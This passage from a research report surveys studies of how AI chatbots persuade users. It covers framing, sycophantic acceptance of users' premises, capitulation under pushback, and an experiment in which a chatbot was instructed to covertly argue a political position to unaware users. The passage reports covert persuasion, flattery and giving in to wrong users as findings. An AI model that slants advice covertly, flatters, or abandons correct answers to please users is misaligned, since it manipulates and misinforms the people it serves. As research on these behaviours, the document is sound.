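One way to find the techniques that do more than inform is to delete a passage and see whether the answer gets worse. In the bus reply, deleting the cost comparison would remove the main reason for the advice, while deleting the compliment would not weaken the advice at all. Poungpeth and colleagues did not apply this test, but their percentages give a rough idea of what would remain without the categories that cover ordinary explanation. Framing alone appeared in a third of replies, and encouragement in more than half of those on mental health. Some of those labels will be wrong, and some framing is unavoidable, but it is hard to believe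 that a stricter definition would exclude every case.

The comparisons between models and topics also hold despite the objection, because the same loose definitions applied to all of them. Even if "logical appeal" only means giving reasons, Claude Sonnet 4 gave reasons more often than the average model, and the models as a group gave them about three times as often as the Reddit commenters.

The list is too broad in some places, and it also lacks a category for concession, which means granting part of the other side's case while keeping one's own conclusion. The nearest categories, as defined in the extended version that Wei and colleagues published, don't cover it. Reciprocity covers restating the other person's arguments, but not admitting that they are right about something. Negotiation means trading favours or resources or reaching a mutually beneficial agreement, and "door-in-the-face"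 means making a large request before a smaller one. A coder who found a concession would have to force it into one of these categories or ignore it.

The audit's coding scheme had no way to record concessions, so the audit can't show how often models concede. That gap may also help explain why the user's style seemed to matter so little. In two of the 15 styles, the user corrected the chatbot or argued with it, which is when concessions should be most common.

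### Does it change minds?

The audit used simulated conversations, so it cannot show whether any of these techniques influenced anyone. In two experiments, people discussed politics with models that had not been instructed to persuade them, and the results differed.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) recruited 935 registered US voters before the 2024 presidential election, of whom 695 discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old models. After five exchanges, Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%, and 24% of the people who had been neutral now leaned towards him. All three models consistently favoured Biden in the conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether this leaning or some other feature of the replies changed people's views.

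Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such effect with newer models. Their 1,523 participants gave opinions on proposals about gun control, immigration, police and taxes, giving each opinion either after a three-minute conversation with a model or without one. For each issue, the researchers chose models whose answers to survey questions were especially liberal or especially conservative. When the researchers told the models only to stay on topic and behave naturally, the conversations moved people towards the model's own position by −0.2 percentage points, which is effectively zero. When they told the same models to argue for that position, the effect was 10.6 points larger.

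That main comparison is between people who talked to conservative models and people who talked to liberal ones, so it would miss a shift common to all the models. If every model moved people equally to the left, for example, the two groups would still not differ. But neither group differed noticeably from people who had talked to a deliberately balanced model or to none, which makes a common shift unlikely.

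The two studies also measured different things. Potter and colleagues had people divide 100 points between two candidates before and after talking, which can detect small shifts. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded a single "support" or "oppose" after each conversation, which misses any shift too small to change someone's answer. Aldahoul and colleagues' result is still the better guide to more recent models, but it doesn't show that the techniques in ordinary replies have no effect. A model that answers a survey like a conservative may present both sides in conversation, in which case its framing and encouragement wouldn't consistently push people in one direction.

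A third experiment tested unrequested persuasion over a much longer period. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first, 1,422 people got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The second group kept the unmodified chatbot. The third also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

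The covert chatbot had instructions to look for conversations that touched on subjects like jobs, money or taxes and to add a sentence or two supporting its side, at most once per conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The covert argument had a smaller effect partly because many people never saw it. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. When the chatbot did raise basic income, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But limited exposure can't fully explain the difference. On a finer scale built from three questions, the estimated effect on people who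 received the covert argument because of the experiment was 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In an earlier test on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It covertly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks, and almost nothing after about nine weeks. So an undisclosed argument can work when the whole conversation is about its subject, but it works much less well as an aside in a conversation about something else.

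This evidence is only indirectly relevant to spontaneous persuasion, because the researchers had given the chatbot a side to argue. The covert remarks about basic income could also have a smaller effect than the framing in the audit's bus reply, because they interrupt a conversation about something else, while that framing concerns the decision the user asked about. We therefore can't treat the 1-point effect as an upper limit on the effect of ordinary advice.

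The group with the unmodified chatbot provides more direct evidence. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot argued against a user's view of basic income with only 0.9% of the group. This figure doesn't count arguments for views that users already held, but it suggests that ordinary chatbots rarely volunteer arguments against their users' politics.

People who talked to the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. In a follow-up analysis, Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the covert chatbot to mention basic income, generated an openly persuasive reply to each, and scored both replies with a publicly available reward model. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. When the openly persuasive reply did not mention basic income, the scores did not clearly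 differ. Approval training might therefore discourage a chatbot from forcing a political cause into an unrelated conversation, but do little to discourage a subtler mention.

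## Framing in model replies

Framing means presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out more than others, which changes how people judge it. It was the second most common technique in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues. A reply can frame a matter by rewording a fact, stressing some considerations over others, or adopting the terms of the user's question.

### Rewording, emphasis and the user's own frame

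Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a classic experiment in which students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 was told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students were told that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, although the outcomes were identical.

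Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life adds less than the one before. If v is the value a person attaches to an outcome, and we leave aside the theory's adjustment of probabilities, then

v(200) > ⅓ · v(600)  and  v(−400) < ⅔ · v(−600)

A certain gain of 200 lives therefore feels better than the gamble, while a certain loss of 400 feels worse than it.

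Emphasis framing changes which considerations the reader has in mind. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. He cites surveys in which most people supported the rights of AIDS patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Each question raised a different genuine consideration, so these people were not necessarily inconsistent, unlike those who choose differently in the two versions of the disease problem.

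A model can also accept the user's frame. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, give the example of a longboarder who has had bad falls, has nearly been hit by a car, and asks how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for doing so, whereas a human adviser replied that the fear was normal and useful.

### One decision in four frames

Suppose a user writes, "My job is a dead end. Should I leave it for a start-up?" The new job pays 10% more and would give them their first team to lead. They have savings for six months and two children who live on their income. Three in ten start-ups of this kind close within two years. Each of these invented replies contains all of those facts:

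| Frame | Reply |
|---|---|
| Risk | Three in ten start-ups like this close within two years, and your savings would last only six months. Your two children live on your income. Against that, you'd earn 10% more and lead your first team. |
| Growth | You'd lead your first team and earn 10% more. Seven in ten start-ups like this are still open after two years, and you have six months of savings to support your two children, who live on your income. |
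| Duty to family | Your two children live on your income, so think first about what they need. The new job pays 10% more, but three in ten start-ups like this close within two years, and you have savings for six months. You'd also lead your first team. |
| The user's own terms | This could get you out of your dead-end job. You'd earn 10% more and lead your first team. Three in ten start-ups like this close within two years, so keep your six months of savings for your two children, who live on your income. |

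The first three replies contain nothing false, and only "dead-end job" in the fourth is open to question. The growth reply would be false if it claimed that start-ups like this never close, and it would omit relevant facts if it didn't mention closures or survival at all. Entman treats omission as part of framing because readers can't weigh what they don't see. It still helps to distinguish omission from other framing, because adding the missing fact fixes an omission, but these replies already contain every fact.

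A reply that explains why start-ups close can be right or wrong about the causes, regardless of what the user decides. But explaining why they close and not why they survive makes a move to a start-up look risky.

### Whether a neutral version exists

The risk and growth replies differ partly in wording. A neutral wording would be "Of ten start-ups like this, seven are still open after two years and three have closed." The word "only" can also be removed. The order is harder to neutralise because something has to come first.

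The family reply has no neutral version, because putting the children first or last is a judgement about what matters. The chatbot could ask the user how they rank security against a better career, but even that question leaves out other things they might care about, such as free time.

If a user calls their job a dead end, a reply that asks what makes it one is more neutral than a reply that adopts the description. This question is often useful, but a chatbot that questioned every premise would be tiresome, and users usually know more about their jobs than it does.

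Some scholars conclude that all description involves framing. According to AURA Lab's university teaching page *Framing (Framing Theory)*, "Communication is never a neutral mirror of events." Entman argues that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. He also doubts that anyone could determine which frame yields the public's "real" opinion, because opposing sides would first have to agree on which frame was most accurate, fair and complete.

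I think this is right about description, but it doesn't make all frames equally fair. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people are normally unaware of alternative frames and would want their preferences not to depend on them. This suggests testing a frame by showing the user the other replies as well, which doesn't require agreement on the best frame. If the growth reply persuades them to take the job and they still want it after reading the risk reply, the frame did little harm. If the growth reply worked only because they hadn't seen the risk reply, it was unfair, whether or not anyone intended it. Entman's similar remedy for journalists is to make two or more interpretations equally salient.

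### When the user's wording changes the advice

Models also respond to framing in users' questions, so a user who asks about the three in ten start-ups that close may get different advice from one who asks about the seven in ten that survive. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' recommendations on high-stakes decisions when the same probabilities were worded as gains, as losses or neutrally. Gain and loss wording produced different recommendations in 32.4% of 6,644 cases. Few of these changes were direct reversals from yes to no, and 98.1% involved the answer "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording. In a matched comparison, converting the probabilities to a standard form cut the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%, so neutral wording can remove most of this kind of framing effect.

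The effect can be much larger when models have to choose between two options. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. More information doesn't reliably reduce the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open up to four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The gap between gain and loss wording fell to within ten points in only two of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. The effect may be much smaller in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The same study cites work by Ge and colleagues that found these models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

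### How often models accept the user's frame

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the main benchmark for framing in model replies. It measures social sycophancy, which they define as excessive preservation of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. Three of its four dimensions are validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side they are on. The fourth, framing sycophancy, is accepting potentially flawed premises instead of probing or challenging them.

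For each prompt p, a judging model (GPT-4o) gives the reply a 1 if it accepts the user's framing and a 0 if it doesn't. The score for a model m on a set of prompts P is

S = (1 / |P|) · Σ [ s_m(p) − s_human(p) ]

so a score of zero means that the model accepts framing as often as people do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on four sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Baseline | Average result for the models |
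|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended requests for advice | Human replies, which accepted the framing 60% of the time | Accepted it 88% of the time |
| 2,000 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole whose authors were judged to be in the wrong | Top-voted human comments | Accepted it 34 points more often than the comments |
| 3,777 statements containing an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me" | 50%, chosen by the researchers | Accepted it 86% of the time |
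| 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides | None | Accepted both sides' framing in 76% of conflicts |

Accepting someone's framing is often sensible, as the human rate of 60% suggests. The Reddit comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people in general, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had already condemned. The two-sided conflicts avoid this problem because they don't depend on the forum's verdict being right. If a model accepts both accounts of the same quarrel, it is mostly agreeing with whoever is speaking.

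Models differ in how often they accept a user's framing. On the posts by people in the wrong, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted the author's framing 21 percentage points less often than the human commenters did. GPT-5 accepted the assumption in about 95% of the statements, the highest rate of the 11 models.

Models' acceptance of a user's framing is hard to train away. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to teach a small Llama model to challenge framing when people would, but its scores barely moved. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better, cutting its acceptance of the user's assumptions from 84% to 21%. This is close to Entman's remedy, but someone who is upset about their partner may not want two opposing views.

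Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of the Reddit posts through newer models in April and May 2026. They compared the API, the connection that developers and most researchers use, with the chat interface that the public uses. The table shows how often each model accepted the poster's framing:

| Model | API | Chat interface |
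|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 62.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 58.9% |

These percentages are probably too high. Two people checked 100 replies and found accepted framing in 31 and 36 of them, while GPT-4o, again the judge, found it in 53. Its agreement with the people was poor (kappa of 0.30 and 0.19), although it had agreed well with annotators in the original benchmark. Still, the same judge scored both columns, so its overcounting is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's 30-point gap.

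Chat interfaces can add hidden instructions, memory and other product features. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these mattered, but the gap suggests that training the underlying model is only part of the reason a chatbot accepts its users' frames. Studies that use the API, including most research on sycophancy, may therefore miss some of the behavior the public sees.

### Frames that models add

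Frames that models introduce are easier to find in news summaries, because researchers can compare each summary with the original article or with a human summary. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that larger models often framed the news more than human writers did. In the human summaries, framing was most common in political news and least common in health and science. Longer summaries were somewhat more likely to contain a frame, but length explained little of the variation in framing.

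*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that AI summaries reduced both political bias and negative emotion. The researchers collected 41,331 summaries written by the AI tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, covering articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The reduction in bias and emotion is compatible with the earlier finding, because a summary can drop an outlet's angry wording and still present a rail strike as a problem for commuters instead of a dispute about pay.

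### Whether framing alone changes people's choices

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with a chatbot in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 Americans to rate, on an eight-point scale, whether US defence spending should fall or rise, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and had the same accurate budget information. One presented it neutrally, one appealed to values that favoured lower spending, and one appealed to values that favoured higher spending. Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to the other two chatbots shifted their preferences in the direction each chatbot favoured.

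The frames didn't work on everyone. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. These participants came to hold their original positions more strongly. Wise and colleagues interpret this as a backfire effect, though some of the change may be ordinary fluctuation between two ratings.

The experiment also lost 178 of its 514 recruits, which could have distorted the comparison if one chatbot drove away more of the people who disagreed with it. The chatbot that favoured cuts talked about spending the money on education and healthcare instead. This is emphasis framing, but it also gives people reasons they may not have thought of, so the result doesn't show that wording alone would have worked.

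In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 2,004 people, using mock search pages about four debated health issues. Compared with no summary, AI summaries that stressed benefits and those that stressed harms each moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the expected direction. Only the harm summaries clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The two kinds of summary presented different facts, so this experiment can't separate the effect of framing from that of information either.

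Researchers chose the frames in both experiments, so neither shows what happens when a model picks one unprompted. A cleaner test would randomly assign one of the four replies above to each person considering a new job, then record what they decide.

### Why raters rarely notice a frame

To a rater who sees only the growth reply, the advice looks accurate, complete and encouraging. The rater would need to compare it with the risk reply to notice the frame, whereas a careful rater can find an arithmetic mistake without seeing another answer. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that excessive affirmation is hard to judge from a single query, so their benchmark looks at patterns across many replies.

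In approval training, raters often compare two replies, but this helps them notice framing only if the replies frame the issue differently. Both replies usually come from the same model, so if that model nearly always accepts the user's framing, both replies usually will. A rater comparing two replies that suggest ways out of a user's "dead-end job" will probably judge them on tone and detail. Users who click thumbs up are even less likely to object to the framing, since it was their own.

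The available preference data fit this account. In three datasets of human and AI preferences, Cheng and colleagues found that 18% of preferred replies to advice queries accepted the user's framing, compared with 19% of rejected replies. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 55% of both preferred and rejected replies did so. Emotional validation and indirect language, by contrast, were significantly more common in preferred replies. Raters may not notice when a reply accepts the user's framing, or they may notice but disagree about whether it is a fault. Either way, training on these choices would probably do little directly to change how often a model accepts a user's framing.

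Two annotators looking for frames in Klem and Peters's study disagreed on 17 of 100 replies, even though they had written criteria. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews on 278 people, who often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

Noticing a slant may not be much protection. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 people discuss politics with partisan or neutral versions of GPT-3.5, a much older model. The partisan versions influenced people who recognised the bias about as much as those who didn't. The experiment didn't randomly assign who recognised the bias, so this is weaker evidence than its main result, but it suggests that telling raters to watch for frames would not be enough.

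## Concession and how it differs from giving in

A concession is easier for users to notice than a frame, because the model openly grants that the other person has a point while keeping its own conclusion. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, divide concession into three moves: one person makes a point, the other accepts it as valid, and then the second person asserts something that seems to conflict with it. According to the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, whom they quote, this should persuade because giving up some claims makes the speaker's position easier to defend and shows that the speaker is fair and objective.

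### Five replies to the same claim

Suppose a chatbot has told someone with a cold that antibiotics won't help, because they don't work on viruses. The user answers, "You're wrong. I took them for my last cold and felt better in three days." Each of these invented replies makes one move:

| Move | Reply |
|---|---|
| Concession | You did feel better three days after you started them. But many colds ease by then without treatment, so antibiotics still aren't worth taking for this one. |
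| Hedging | Antibiotics probably don't do much for most colds. |
| Rapport | Two colds in one winter is miserable. Antibiotics still won't help, because they don't work on viruses. |
| Flattery | You clearly pay close attention to your health. Antibiotics still won't help, because they don't work on viruses. |
| Capitulation | You're right, I'm sorry. Antibiotics should help with this cold too. |

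Only the concession deals with the user's evidence. Rapport addresses the user's feelings and flattery addresses the user's character, so either could come before any argument. Hedging weakens the chatbot's claim, which is honest when the evidence is uncertain, but here it understates what doctors know. Capitulation gives up the conclusion because the user objected.

### Telling concession from capitulation

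A model concedes when it grants a point but keeps its conclusion. If it drops the conclusion because of a good new reason, it has changed its mind, as it should. If it drops the conclusion without such a reason, it has given in.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) turns the first question into a rule of a debating game. A speaker who concedes a minor claim adds it to their list of commitments and carries on, but a speaker who concedes the opponent's opening claim loses the game.

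Real replies are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot answers, "Antibiotics don't usually help with colds, but everyone is different, you know your body best, and if they worked last time, I can see why you'd want them again." The original conclusion is still there, but the user could take the antibiotics or not and feel that the chatbot agreed, so this should count as capitulation. By contrast, "They won't help your cold, but see a doctor if you get worse, because you might have a bacterial infection as well" is a real concession, since it narrows the conclusion but still makes clear what the user should do.

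A model can also appear to give in without changing its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with phrases like "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers. Lee measured this by adding "Final answer: (" to the end of each reply and checking which option the model preferred. Ordinary users don't do this, so they may reasonably take the apology as a change of mind. The reply itself therefore has to state the model's conclusion.

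A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives no reason to change an answer, but the model may recheck its work and find a mistake. If it then corrects the answer, it has changed its mind, because it found the reason itself. This can be hard to tell from giving in when there is only a single reply to judge, since a model can also invent a mistake to justify giving in. Researchers therefore compare many conversations in which the user is right with many in which the user is wrong.

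### Raising an objection and answering it

Researchers studied a similar choice long before chatbots existed. A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also raises objections, which it may or may not refute. Daniel O'Keefe compared them in a 1999 meta-analysis, whose results appear in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). In 42 studies, messages that raised and refuted objections persuaded people slightly more than one-sided messages did (r = 0.08). In 65 studies, messages that raised objections without refuting them persuaded people slightly less (r = −0.05). *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with 17 messages, found the same order of persuasiveness.

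These effects are small. If half of all readers accept a conclusion, a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to about 54% accepting it after the two-sided message and 46% after the one-sided message. The two results also nearly cancel out. O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed all 107 studies together in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) and found an average correlation of −0.002. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.277 to 0.273.

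Some of that spread comes from mixing answered and unanswered objections. But O'Keefe and Hoeken found similar uncertainty when they narrowed their analysis to particular kinds of message or audience. Across 15 choices that persuaders face, including this one, they calculated 93 such intervals, and 90 included both positive and negative values. Answering objections probably helps on average, but it could easily backfire in a particular case.

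The concession about antibiotics resembles a two-sided message that answers the objection, because it explains why the quick recovery proves little. Without its second sentence, the concession would leave the objection unanswered. The resemblance is only partial, because a concession accepts that some of the objection is right, while a refutation usually shows that it is wrong. Chatbot users have also often raised the objection themselves, so a one-sided reply would look evasive to them in a way that a one-sided leaflet wouldn't.

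### Concession on Change My View

Reddit's Change My View forum is closer to a conversation. People post an opinion, others argue with it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied 3,051 of these discussions. They had a language model describe the strategies in each reply, grouped the roughly 1,700 resulting phrases into ten categories, and had the model label the replies again with those categories. They then tested whether the labels, combined with a model's forecast of each discussion, predicted a delta. Five of the ten strategies had a statistically significant association:

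| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

A positive number means deltas were more common when the strategy was used, after accounting for the other strategies. The analysis also lets a strategy's effect depend on the forecast, so these numbers don't translate into a single change in the odds.

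The companion paper, *Change My View: How Rhetorical Strategy Modulates Rational Belief Change* (2026), gives the example of someone who argues that a well-paid but unpleasant job beats an enjoyable job that pays less. One commenter begins by telling the poster there is a problem with their thinking, and fails to persuade them. Another agrees that a move from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make a person happier even if the work were dull, then argues that money matters less once people are comfortable. That discussion ended in a delta, which marks a changed view.

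The persuaders were people, and nobody randomly assigned their strategies. Someone may concede a point because the poster has already begun to soften, in which case the concession didn't cause the change of mind. Replies that concede may also be longer or more careful. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet controlled for length, topic or position in the discussion. They also warn that their "logical reasoning" label may cover replies that merely mention evidence, so its negative coefficient is a poor reason to avoid logic.

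An earlier study of the same collection, by Musi and colleagues, found no advantage for concession. They compared winning comments with losing ones on similar topics, and had people judge whether words like "but" and "however" introduced a concession. They found 262 concessions in the winning comments and 314 in the losing ones, which they describe as a fairly equal distribution. In one of their three samples, concessions were significantly less common in the winning comments. They suggest that the forum's rules make concessions so routine that readers discount them.

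The studies probably disagree because they measured different things. The category used by Freeborn and colleagues also includes offering compromises and finding common ground, which may explain as much of the +0.86 as concession does. Musi and colleagues used a stricter definition and matched the comments by topic, but they missed concessions that didn't contain one of their four marker words. Neither study is strong evidence that granting a point changes minds.

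### How often models give in

Tests of models under pushback mostly record whether the final answer changes, so they measure capitulation better than concession. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most informative of these tests in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, then had a simulated user push for a different answer. Sometimes the model was right and the user was wrong, and sometimes the reverse. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never explained why the other answer was better.

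| Model | Adopted the answer of a user who was wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | At most 25% of conversations |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% |

Basta and colleagues call this "concession", but it is mostly capitulation as this report uses the term. When the user asked the models to double-check without offering another answer, they changed a correct answer in at most 21% of conversations, and Llama in only 4%. Most of the yielding was therefore a response to the user's disagreement.

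A low rate could simply mean that a model is stubborn. Basta and colleagues therefore measure how well each model discriminates between users who are right and users who are wrong:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score z(H) − z(F) measures how well a model distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong when it decides whether to yield. H is the share of conversations in which the model yields to a user who is right, F is the share in which it yields to one who is wrong, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A model that yields to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong scores 1.68. One that yields to 95% and 85% accepts more corrections but scores only 0.61. The GPT-6 models scored 1.5–1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9. Llama yielded so often to everyone that its score was meaningless.

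When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to yield and four became worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones, although none of them could look the book up. Stronger wording had little effect, except that it made the GPT-6 models yield less. When users claimed authority, telling Llama to change its answer only for good reasons cut its yielding to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its acceptance of correct challenges from 99% to 38%.

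A model that gives in when answering a question may still refuse to take an action it shouldn't. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-service agents and had to verify users before changing their accounts. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule under pressure.

Pushback can even improve a model's accuracy if the model has room to think. Lee calculates the change as

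Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the share of questions the model first gets right, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects after a challenge, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B, another small model, began with 66% right. When Lee limited its replies to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, for a gain of 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or 5.7 points.

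Other tests of small models are less encouraging. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that under pushback two models dropped 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers to trivia questions but corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that empty challenges break correct answers without repairing wrong ones. Question format may explain part of the difference. Lee's questions had four options, so a model that abandons a wrong answer at random has a one-in-three chance of landing on the right one, while on an open trivia question it has almost none. Still, Qwen3-4B corrected more than a third of its wrong answers, so random switching can't account for all of its improvement.

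Giving in seems to become more common after pretraining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares models fresh from pretraining with the versions that developers released. When asked "Are you sure?", the pretrained models mostly gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers, and almost none of those they held most firmly. The released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named another answer, several released models gave in about as often whether or not they had been certain. A model that was weighing evidence would defend its firmest answers better than its loosely held ones. The comparison can't isolate the effect of approval training, though, because the released models also learned from demonstrations.

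Giving up can also be the right response. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told models to argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. The models abandoned their side in 8.0% of conversations when the answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Almost half of these reversals concerned a sourdough starter that doubles every day. Models had to argue that it would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, but simple arithmetic shows that the answer is day 9, so they had a good reason to change their minds. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the last experiment, never abandoned its side in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the sourdough question.

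### Whether an agreeable opening wins trust

There is little direct evidence on concession by models. Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday replies had no category for concession, and the pushback tests score a model's answers but not the points it grants along the way.

Opinion essays give some indication of what models do unprompted. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from New York Times debates and compared their essays with those of the newspaper's contributors. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of the human ones. This suggests that the models hedged more, but not necessarily that they conceded more. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, the typical essay from each of the five models granted that basic hygiene matters and then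 argued for moderation. Only two of the nine human writers made a similar argument.

Jones and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to showing whether an agreeable opening helps a model persuade. They had a model label the strategies used in 3,563 conversations, most between a person and a model. In 52%, the persuader acknowledged the other person's view, for example with "that's a common thought". When the person initially disagreed with the model, acknowledgement was associated with lower odds of persuading them (odds ratio 0.39), and flattery with higher odds (1.55).

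Acknowledgement probably didn't cause the failures. Models used it more when people disagreed with them, and its association with failure was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the person's resistance and the model's other strategies. Flattery in the model's first message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, even after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. But the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so they can't be sure it caused the difference.

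"That's a common thought" grants that a belief is understandable without granting that any of it is true, so it also isn't quite a concession. The models in these experiments acknowledged people's views more often when defending a false answer than a true one. An experiment on concession would have to give people the same argument with and without a granted point, then measure whether they trust the model's next claim. Until someone runs it, users have little reason to treat a sympathetic opening as a sign of reliability.

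## Facts, figures and the number of claims

Researchers attribute models' persuasiveness to the specific claims they supply more often than to framing or concession. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The count usually leaves out common knowledge, so the bus reply, which mentions that cars need fuel and insurance, would score close to zero. A version that gave the average cost of insuring a car, the price of a monthly bus pass and the yearly number of road accidents would score three.

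### Eight strategies on 707 issues

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK (42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Most talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 models instructed to argue for the statement, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 issues included high-speed rail and tax breaks for private schools.

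The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to lead with evidence, focus on facts the user was unlikely to know, and cite specific studies. The others called for storytelling, appeals to what other people think, moral reframing (tying the issue to the user's own values), deep canvassing (drawing out the user's views before arguing), parliamentary-style debate, or any mixture of these.

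With the basic prompt, models shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points. The information prompt added 2.29 points, and the next best prompt added 1.37. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, at least as these models carried them out.

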